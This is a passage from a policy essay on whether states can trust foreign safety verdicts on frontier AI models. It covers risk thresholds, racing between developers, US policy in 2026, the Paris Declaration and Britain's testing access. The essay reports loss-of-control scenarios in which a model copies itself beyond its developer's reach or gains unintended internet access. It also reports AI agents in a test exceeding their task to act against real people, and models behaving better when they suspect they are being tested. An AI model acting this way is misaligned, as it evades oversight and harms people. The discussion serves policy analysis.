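The American public would have been in danger as well. A pathogen is the clearest case of harm that reaches both the approving state and other countries, so it is a poor example for arguing that the approving state has nothing to lose.

### Loss of control, and harm before release

Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Who would be harmed depends on what the model was trying to do and which systems it could reach, so any account of the damage is speculative. The chance of undoing the loss of control would depend on whether the model had copied itself to computers the developer didn't control. If it had, the problem would resemble the theft of a model's weights, except that the model would be directing its own use.

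Harm could occur before anyone had a product to approve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that powerful models create global externalities during development as well as deployment. A developer can give a model access to tools and computers during training, and staff may use a finished model internally for months before customers see it. A thief might also prefer an unreleased model to one already on sale.

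Suppose a model in training gained internet access that its developer had not meant to give it. An authority that gives its verdict only at release would have no say over how the developer contained the model or whether training should stop.

Drugs can also do harm before approval, as thalidomide did in American trials. But a doctor had to give each patient the tablets, and only those patients and their unborn children were at risk. A dangerous model in training could in principle harm people who had no contact with the developer. Nobody would yet have asked their governments to accept or refuse a safety verdict, and the governments might not have known that the model existed.

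*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a procedure in which most incidents are assessed for the severity of harm. Theft of model weights, loss of developer control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would skip that stage. Governments would alert each other about these before anyone had confirmed any harm, because the time to intervene may be short and no single organisation can see everything happening. A state can usually wait for injury reports from other countries before banning a drug, as India did with thalidomide in 1962. With these three dangers, the first confirmed harm may come too late to be a useful warning.

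### Cross-border harm as one test among four

Harm that crosses borders is only one reason to govern AI internationally. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, look for the areas where cooperation would be worth its costs. They examine nine areas of policy and consider four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities
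- regulatory arbitrage, where firms move to escape strict rules
- uneven capacity to govern, where some states lack the staff or expertise
- interoperability, meaning whether national rules fit together well enough for firms to work under all of them

They find strong benefits from international cooperation in evaluating models, monitoring incidents, setting procedures for managing risk, overseeing the companies that supply computing power, and tracking where digital content came from. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. States would therefore gain from cooperating on most of what an authority would need for a safety verdict on a frontier model.

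Two of the four factors count against relying on a foreign verdict, and two count in favour. Externalities and arbitrage are reasons for distrust, since the approving state may ignore harm abroad or lower its standards to attract developers. Uneven capacity is a reason for reliance, because a state without the staff to test a frontier model may have no verdict except a foreign one. Interoperability favours mutual recognition for the same reasons as it does with drug factories and aircraft parts. A small country could therefore have the most reason to distrust a foreign AI verdict while being the least able to reach its own.

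The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same four problems, along with the drawbacks of solving them through international coordination. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments with different priorities. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the risk is a pathogen than when it is bad advice from a chatbot.

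### Harms that stay local

Much of the harm from AI is closer to the harm from an ordinary product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a paper on cross-border liability, gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. The model is foreign, but the firm and the patients are in the same country, so that country's government can order the firm to stop if the chatbot gives patients wrong information. In another of Tran's examples, ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal. A state that distrusts the foreign verdict can remove most of the danger of such harms by restricting the model at home.

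The approving state's own people are also often the first to be exposed. The developer's staff work with a model before anyone else, and its home market may be its earliest and largest. Faults that show up in everyday use are therefore likely to hurt people at home early, as they would with a new drug. Several of the leading models are American, and the victims of deliberate misuse include the US federal agencies that CISA helped. Artex can run on American models as well as Chinese ones.

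Refusing a product does not always keep it out. Tapentadol pills reached West Africa although officials there said they were illegal, and smuggled thalidomide injured children in East Germany. A ban on the MAX in European airspace alone would not have saved the Europeans who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. But a smuggled pill harms the people who take it, or their unborn children, and a passenger has to board the aircraft to be at risk. Refusal still protected most people in those countries, whereas a ban on using an AI model may not reduce the danger from foreign attackers at all.

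A state can respond to that danger by improving its own defences, whatever it thinks of the verdict. The NCSC found that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, which is encouraging, though countries with few security specialists will find the advice harder to follow. Attackers may also get better at avoiding detection. Current tools make a lot of noise on a network, but the NCSC warns that future ones may not.

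## Is it enough that the approving state would suffer too?

A catastrophe large enough to reach every country would also kill people in the state that approved the model, so that state would have at least as much reason to be strict about a frontier model as about a drug or an aircraft. This is the hardest objection to answer for anyone who thinks that frontier AI removes the basis for relying on foreign verdicts.

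Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours developing it faster, made a similar point about companies in a comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors. The guide argued that AI companies keep the profits while society bears the costs, like chemical firms that pollute rivers or banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Barnett replied that developers would share any existential risk with everyone else, so it is unclear why they would race dangerously if they were rational and informed. He later argued that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would die too if AI caused human extinction, and that even a survivor in a bunker would have lost countless acquaintances and a working economy.

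Barnett thinks the main problem is ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over many years. If the main problem is that others bear the harm developers cause, governments could tax or regulate developers, but if nobody understands the consequences, the priority is to investigate them. The 737 MAX supports Barnett's view, since the FAA approved the aircraft without understanding MCAS, even though it had American passengers to protect.

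If the approving state would suffer too, other states have some reassurance that it wants to avoid disaster. They also need to know how large a chance of disaster it would accept in return for the benefits.

### How much risk a state would accept

Suppose a state counts only its own people's gains and losses, and approves a product when the gain exceeds the expected loss. If G is the gain, L is the loss from a disaster and p is the probability of disaster, the state approves when

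p × L < G, which means p < G / L.

The state's risk threshold is therefore G / L. This formula is simpler than the one for banks because the state gets the gain whether or not a disaster follows. The two formulas give nearly the same result when thresholds are low.

The table applies the formula to an ordinary product and to a frontier model. The figures are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.

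| Product and state | Gain | Loss in a disaster | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product, approving state | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary product, importing state | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Frontier model, approving state | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Frontier model, other state | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Frontier model, both states together | 110 | 4,000 | 2.75% |

The importer of the ordinary product gains a fifth as much as the approving state and could lose a fifth as much, so both would accept the same risk. The importer can therefore rely on the verdict even if the approving state cares nothing for foreigners. A disaster with the frontier model would hurt both states equally, but the approving state gains ten times as much from the model because most of the developer's profits, jobs and taxes are there. It would therefore accept a risk of disaster ten times as high as the importer would.

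Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster. The approving state expects to lose 60 and gain 100, so it approves. The other state expects to lose 60 and gain 10. Together they expect to lose 120 and gain 110, so the approval leaves them worse off as a pair, even though the approving state neither lied nor misjudged the danger.

The approving state's own exposure to harm still does some good, because it leads the state to refuse any model with a risk above 5 percent. A state with nothing to lose would approve every model. But the other state is still worse off when a model with a risk between 0.5 and 5 percent is approved. Up to 2.75 percent, the approving state gains more than the other loses, while above that the two states together lose more than they gain.

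If the approving state gave the other state's gains and losses a tenth of the weight of its own, its threshold would fall only from 5 to 4.6 percent. At half weight it would fall to 3.5 percent, and at equal weight to 2.75 percent.

The disagreement depends on the assumption that one state gets most of the gains. If the other state also gained 100, both thresholds would be 5 percent. India and many poorer countries judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Wider access would raise these countries' gains and bring their thresholds closer to the approving state's. But if access came through weights that anyone could copy, it might also raise the risk.

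### What an approval tells another state

Other states may see only the approval and not the estimate of risk behind it. Suppose one of them knows that the approving state's threshold is 5 percent, but thinks the model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. From the approval, it can infer that the risk is below 5 percent, with an average of 2.5 percent. That is lower than its earlier estimate of 5 percent, but still five times its own threshold of 0.5 percent. It expects to lose 50 for a gain of 10. Only one in ten approved models would have a risk below its threshold.

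A stricter state would find a laxer state's refusal more useful than its approval. If a state that tolerates a 5 percent risk rejects a model, a state that tolerates only 0.5 percent can be confident that it would have rejected the model too.

The approving state could try to help by announcing its actual estimate. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) why other states might learn little from the announcement. In their model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. If the two prefer somewhat different decisions, the sender can credibly indicate only a range, not an exact figure. As their interests move further apart, the ranges become fewer and broader, until the receiver learns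 nothing from any message.

Suppose the approving state wants the other state to open its market to every model with a risk below 5 percent. If the other state believed any announced figure below 0.5 percent, the approving state would have a reason to announce 0.4 percent when the true figure was 4 percent. Knowing this, the other state would take every reassuring figure to mean only "below 5 percent" and would still keep its market closed.

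States can rely on each other without having identical interests. When risks are spread evenly, as in this example, the average risk among approved models is half the approving state's threshold. Another state can therefore rely on the approvals if its own threshold is above that average. A state with a threshold of 3 percent would benefit on average, though it would sometimes accept a model it would have refused had it known the risk.

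The answer also depends on how dangerous most models are. Suppose nine in ten carry a risk of 0.1 percent, and the rest range evenly from 0 to 10 percent. The average risk among approved models is then about 0.23 percent, and even the cautious state can rely on approvals in general. Airliner importers are in a similar position because decades of safe flying give them reason to expect most new designs to be sound, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes from frontier models.

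A state's acceptance of a model may also be weak evidence that it trusts the verdict. Since a ban at home may give little protection from a model in use abroad, the other state might as well accept the model and take the gain of 10. Governments could therefore welcome a model whose release they would have vetoed given the chance.

### When a disaster would kill everyone

Human extinction is the extreme case of shared exposure. A state with 5 percent of the world's people, slightly more than the American share, would bear 5 percent of the loss. If it also received 5 percent of the gains from a frontier model, its risk threshold for approving the model would be the same as the world's. It would then make the right decision for humanity even if it considered only its own interests.

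Now suppose that the same state receives half the gains. Its gain is ten times larger and its loss is unchanged, so its threshold is ten times the world's. If the world should accept a risk of no more than 0.1 percent, this state would accept up to 1 percent, even though the disaster would kill all its citizens. A state's strictness depends on the ratio of its gain to its loss, and full exposure to the disaster determines only the loss.

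Even people who would certainly die in a disaster might accept a high risk if they expected enough in return. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the choice of when to build superintelligent AI from the viewpoint of people already alive, who might benefit from faster medical progress. In the simplest version of his model, a 96 percent chance of catastrophe was acceptable. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI, and 1,000 years with it, would gain years on average by accepting any risk of death below 96 percent.

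Barnett defended Bostrom's paper against a critic by pointing out that the 96 percent figure is not its conclusion. Bostrom then accounts for the diminishing value of extra benefits and people's preference for having them sooner, which can favour waiting longer and taking less risk. Barnett also says the case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low. A government could accept a risk far below 96 percent and still tolerate much more danger than its neighbours would.

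### Racing against a rival

Rivalry can make competitors take risks that none of them would take alone, even if a disaster would be equally bad for all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

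A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since it matters who wins only if the AI works. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε / n. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost:

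s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

If the result is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and e is 0.5, both take full precautions. A team with no rivals would also take full precautions, because it could gain nothing by cutting corners.

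The model is a serious challenge to Barnett's suggestion that rational, informed developers might have no reason to race. Its teams are rational, and they all get nothing if there is a disaster. Better information can even increase the danger. If the two bitter rivals know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The chance is also 67 percent if they know each other's capabilities, because a leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind.

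Barnett's reasoning holds in the model if the teams don't care who wins. The result also depends on the first AI being decisive and on cutting safety giving a real advantage. The danger falls when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a large μ).

Governments that approve models could face the same pressure. The approving state in the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 2,000, would normally refuse a model with an 8 percent risk, because the expected loss of 160 exceeds the gain. But if officials believe that a rival country will respond to a refusal by releasing a model with a 6 percent risk and no benefit to them, refusing means an expected loss of 120. Approving means a net expected loss of 60, so they approve. Fear of the rival has raised the highest risk they will accept from 5 to 11 percent.

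That calculation is correct only if approving the model prevents the rival's release. If the rival will go ahead anyway, approval adds a second danger to the first, and the threshold returns to about 5 percent. Officials who argue that another country would otherwise release a model first therefore need some reason to think their approval would prevent that release.

Competition can also increase what a state gains from leniency. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out in *AI regulation* that companies can share their profits with a country that regulates them lightly, while people elsewhere bear some of the costs. Their example is Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, and the government had an incentive to lower taxes and regulatory demands further at the expense of other EU countries. A state that attracted an AI developer this way would have a higher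 threshold, although the model would be no safer. Lancieri and colleagues add that companies seem to move production abroad fairly rarely in response to new rules, partly because governments can extend those rules beyond their borders.

### Over-optimism and blame for delay

So far the states in these examples have known the probability of disaster. In practice they would have only estimates, and when a danger crosses borders, one state's mistake can harm the others. Suppose that five states could each release the same kind of model, and that its true risk exceeds every state's threshold for approval. If each state independently has a one in five chance of underestimating the risk and approving the model, the chance that at least one approves is 67 percent. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most optimistic party decides for everyone, the unilateralist's curse.

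A state that ignores harm abroad may spend too little on finding out how dangerous a model is. Barnett treats ignorance and externalities as separate problems, but a state's incentives also affect how hard it tries to reduce its ignorance. The approving state in the table would approve the model whether the risk was 0.4 percent or 4 percent, so it has no use for a test that can tell the two apart. The other state would need that test, because it would approve the model at 0.4 percent and refuse it at 4 percent.

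The officials who make the decision also have their own reasons to be strict or lenient. Critics of drug regulators often say that they are too cautious, because the public blames them for a harmful drug but seldom notices the patients who died waiting for a good one. With frontier AI, as with the 737 MAX, officials could instead be pushed toward leniency, because the losses from a delay are visible at once. If an approved model caused extinction, nobody would be left to blame the official who approved it. Fear of dying would still give that official a reason to be careful, but an individual might worry more about losing a job than about a risk of extinction of 1 percent or less.

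The main US government centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may already face such pressure. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The request brings the people assessing the models closer to politicians who have promised American leadership in AI, though it is not evidence that anyone altered a test result.

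### American policy in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It also said that nothing in the scheme authorised mandatory licensing or approval, so agencies gained no power to issue a binding safety verdict.

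The government had considered a longer access period. In late May, it abruptly postponed a nearly identical order after inviting leading AI executives to the White House, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A shorter period burdens developers less but gives the government less time to find problems.

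The June order is consistent with a state that has a great deal to gain. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation", aims for "global AI dominance", and discusses threats to the United States but not harm to people elsewhere. However, a government that tolerates little risk might have issued the same order if it thought catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Outsiders cannot tell from a lenient policy alone whether a state tolerates a high risk or believes the risk is low.

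The scheme was also hard for other countries to assess, because a state that wanted to rely on the American tests could not read the rules for them. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

The White House asked more of developers in the autumn, though still mostly by agreement. At the end of September, it announced another executive order and an accord with six companies. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and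 industry accord*.

In October a White House task force began work and told developers to report incidents in which models went rogue (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December the six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

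Members of Congress proposed to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Rules for release | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
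| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with danger before release, because it would require testing before a company used a model internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration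 already does. If so, developers had less freedom to refuse than the June order suggests.

The sponsors argue mainly from American interests. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote of an existential threat to humankind in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but also stressed disruption to the American economy, national security and everyday life.

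These bills are good evidence for the objection that shared exposure still works. Legislators in a country with much to gain from frontier AI want the power to stop its own companies from releasing dangerous models, largely because they think Americans are in danger. None of the bills had become law by early December. Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

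A strict American law would protect foreigners from risks that Americans also refuse to take, but it might not protect them from a risk that Americans accept because the benefits to the United States are large. Giving a regulator the power to refuse a model also does not settle how high the risk would have to be before the regulator refused one.

### What China's position adds

Chinese institutions have also recognised catastrophic risks from AI. GCSP's article reports that China's TC260, a national standards committee, has a framework with a special tier for advanced systems, starting at around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia requires developers to test for extreme dangers before release, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott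 Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

The article finds that governments with little else in common worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It argues that they can cooperate because some outcomes would be "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously". This shared-exposure argument is plausible for rivals, but only up to a point. Neither government gives up much by keeping models away from terrorists, but each would give up far more by holding back a leading model from one of its own companies, especially if it expected the other to go ahead.

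Published frameworks are also weaker evidence than decisions about particular models. Chinese companies kept releasing open models during 2026, including GLM-5.2. As with the American order, these releases could reflect a high tolerance for risk or a belief that the models were not dangerous enough to hold back.

A government can use the figure of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to examine, but not how much risk to accept. Two governments could agree on the four dangers, run the same tests on the same model and estimate the same probability of disaster, yet still disagree about whether to approve the model.

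## Can a relying state check an AI verdict for itself?

A relying state that tested a frontier model itself could apply its own risk threshold to the results. It would not have to guess from a bare approval whether the approving state had found a risk of 0.4 percent or 4 percent, and it would have less need to trust any figure that state announced.

EASA did something similar when it investigated the 737 MAX for itself, but it could keep the aircraft out of Europe until Boeing answered its questions. A state that dislikes what it finds in a frontier model usually can't stop the developer from releasing it elsewhere. The state can still report flaws to the developer, prepare its own defences and press the approving state to reconsider. OpenAI, for example, began fixing the flaws that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it tested GPT-5 by agreement with the company.

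### What a foreign tester needs

Anyone can test a model that is on sale by paying to use it. This shows how the product treats ordinary users, but too late to influence the release. If the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the tester also can't tell whether it lacks the capability or a safeguard blocked the answer. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguard, and people would then be protected only if the model lacked the capability.

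In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI asked for access to the model that the developer would deploy, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wanted enough time, and regular discussions with the developer's staff about the model's capabilities, the planned safeguards and the results of internal tests.

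| Access | What the tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | How the model responds to ordinary users | Whether a refusal reflects a safeguard or a lack of ability |
| The model before release | Whether it has flaws that the developer could still fix | Whether later changes add new ones |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
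| Fine-tuning | Whether a little extra training brings out abilities or weakens safeguards | What much more training could do |
| The developer's records | Whether the developer found something the tester missed, and how well it protects the weights | Whether the records are complete |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | That the findings apply to what people are using | Whether they still apply after an update |

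Testing a model with its safeguards both on and off is particularly informative. If the model gives dangerous help only when they are off, its safety depends on the safeguards and on the developer's security. If it fails at the task either way, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, though a more skilled tester might get more out of it. AISI wanted the developer's own results because, if the developer's staff got much better performance on a similar task, AISI would know that its own methods were missing some of the model's ability.

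It is hard to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A tester who has the files can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. But customers who use a model on the developer's servers never see the files. The developer can also change the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model without altering the weights. A tester must therefore inspect the servers or take the developer's word. Aviation handles a similar problem by certifying each aircraft as well as the design. An AI verdict would need some equivalent, which the authority would have to renew after any significant change.

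Few outside testers get all of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on confidential information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. With such a scale, a relying state would know how thoroughly the tester had checked as well as what the tester concluded.

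Giving outside testers access to a model also creates dangers. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about them for *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026). Louise Marie Hurel, one of the researchers, listed leaks of intellectual property, compromise of the model and exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, in remarks published in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A version without safeguards would be especially attractive to thieves. Developers therefore have legitimate reasons to turn some testers away, so a foreign government cannot easily tell whether a refusal hides a problem.

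### Britain's access to American models

Britain has probably come closer than any other relying state to checking American models for itself. It set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have let the institute test their models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explains that they do so voluntarily.

That access faltered in September 2026, when Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to some American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to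 the institute.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". In July, Constantin (2026) had already reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

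The official's reason is understandable, since a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and most governments would want to protect their own networks first. It is not evidence that Washington was trying to hide a dangerous model from Britain. But if a developer releases a model soon after the American review, British testers may have no time to examine it, and Britain will have had less time than America to prepare, even if both face the same attackers.

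AISI also had trouble with its own tests. In August it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken "sustained action against real people". It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and the pause overlapped with the American request. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It then resumed most of the work. The White House official gave other reasons for the request, but an approving state could reasonably ask how safely a foreign institute runs its tests before letting it have a powerful model.

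On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access resumed for at least one model, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, includes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

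The two newspaper reports were less than three weeks apart, so the interruption may have done little practical harm. But it showed that British testing depended on American consent as well as the developers' goodwill, since a request from the US government was apparently enough to halt it. The FAA and EASA each have an agreed right to information about designs the other has approved, but AISI had no such right.

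Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. That would give AISI more leverage, but a developer could delay its British launch, and the US government could forbid developers to share their models. Its June order barring foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models would presumably have covered British testers. A relying state is most likely to lose access when it disagrees with the approving state about a model, which is also when it most needs its own evidence.

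### What the Paris Declaration promises

A month after the reported reversal, several governments and companies made a broader commitment to testing by signing the Paris Declaration. They signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The number of signatories depends on the version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. According to that version, the text remained open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits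 one of the companies, Sakana AI.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration therefore binds neither of the two states whose verdicts matter most, and the American companies that signed it still have to deal with a government that has not.

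The signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would focus on misuse, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results.

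Comparable results would help a relying state. At present two institutes can test the same model in different ways, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the model or the method. But the exception for sensitive findings could be large. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might be the evidence a foreign government most needs, and nobody should put it in a public repository.

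The developers' promise of access also comes with heavy conditions. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Under those arrangements, the White House kept models from British testers in September. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the urgent needs participants agreed on, but the Canadian text omits it. Even the Dutch text gives no state a right to check another's findings.

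Another commitment is to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. The wording allows mutual recognition, since one country's authority could recognise standards set by another. It does not specify which authority is competent when a developer is in one country and the people at risk are in others. In practice the developer's home state has the most power to inspect and stop it, so the text could easily leave the verdict on an American model to American authorities.

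The signatories also set no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc reported, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Under the declaration, a state with a low risk threshold would know more about a model but have no more power to stop its release.

### How testing institutes work together

The declaration's signatories recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can help make methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This group of government testing bodies began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members that included the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. Its technical work is useful, but the declaration does not give it any right to obtain a model, so its members still depend on whatever access each can negotiate.

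Britain and Canada have a closer arrangement, which they renewed on 13 October 2026. Under the terms in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly share information about frontier capabilities, new risks and test methods. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This partly solves the problem of how to share findings that are too dangerous to publish, but only for countries in the alliance.

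The partnership also aims at standards that would let each country recognise the other's security practices. This is well short of mutual recognition of safety verdicts. Two relying states can divide the work and check each other's methods, but neither can give the other access to an American model that the developer has withheld from both. If only one state has access, the other could learn a great deal from its results, provided the developer's terms allow them to be shared.

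### Honest testers can be wrong

Testing by a relying state mainly guards against bias. British officials have less to gain from an American developer's success than American officials do, so they have less reason to overlook a problem. But an institute that relies on voluntary access might hesitate to embarrass the companies that provide it, and a state with a rival developer could have a motive to exaggerate a model's faults.

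An unbiased tester can still make mistakes. EASA's engineers had no reason to favour Boeing, but they missed MCAS. In 2024 AISI thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system was safe, in a passage quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), found that tests still often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world, for instance because the test setting differs too much from actual use.

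The number of tests also limits what a clean result can show. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1 percent, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 1 percent, but not against lower rates. At 1 percent, a million attempts by users would succeed about 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that attackers behave like the testers, but they may be more patient or learn from each failure.

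Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, as AISI found in its December report, and a model that suspects this might behave better in the test than in use.

A second tester helps most when its mistakes differ from the first tester's. If two institutes each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. If they run the same test in the same way, both will miss it 30 percent of the time, so the second test adds nothing. The common framework that the Paris signatories want could lead institutes to miss the same things. A public repository of tests would also let developers prepare for them, much as Chinese officials concentrated on the pollution that the monitoring stations measured. States would do better to share formats and results but keep some tests of their own, including a few secret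 ones.

None of these tests directly measures the probability of disaster. A tester can find that a model gives useful help with part of an attack, but the risk also depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and how well defenders would respond. So two honest institutes with identical results could estimate very different risks. A relying state with its own experts can at least see which assumptions produced an estimate and replace the ones it doubts.

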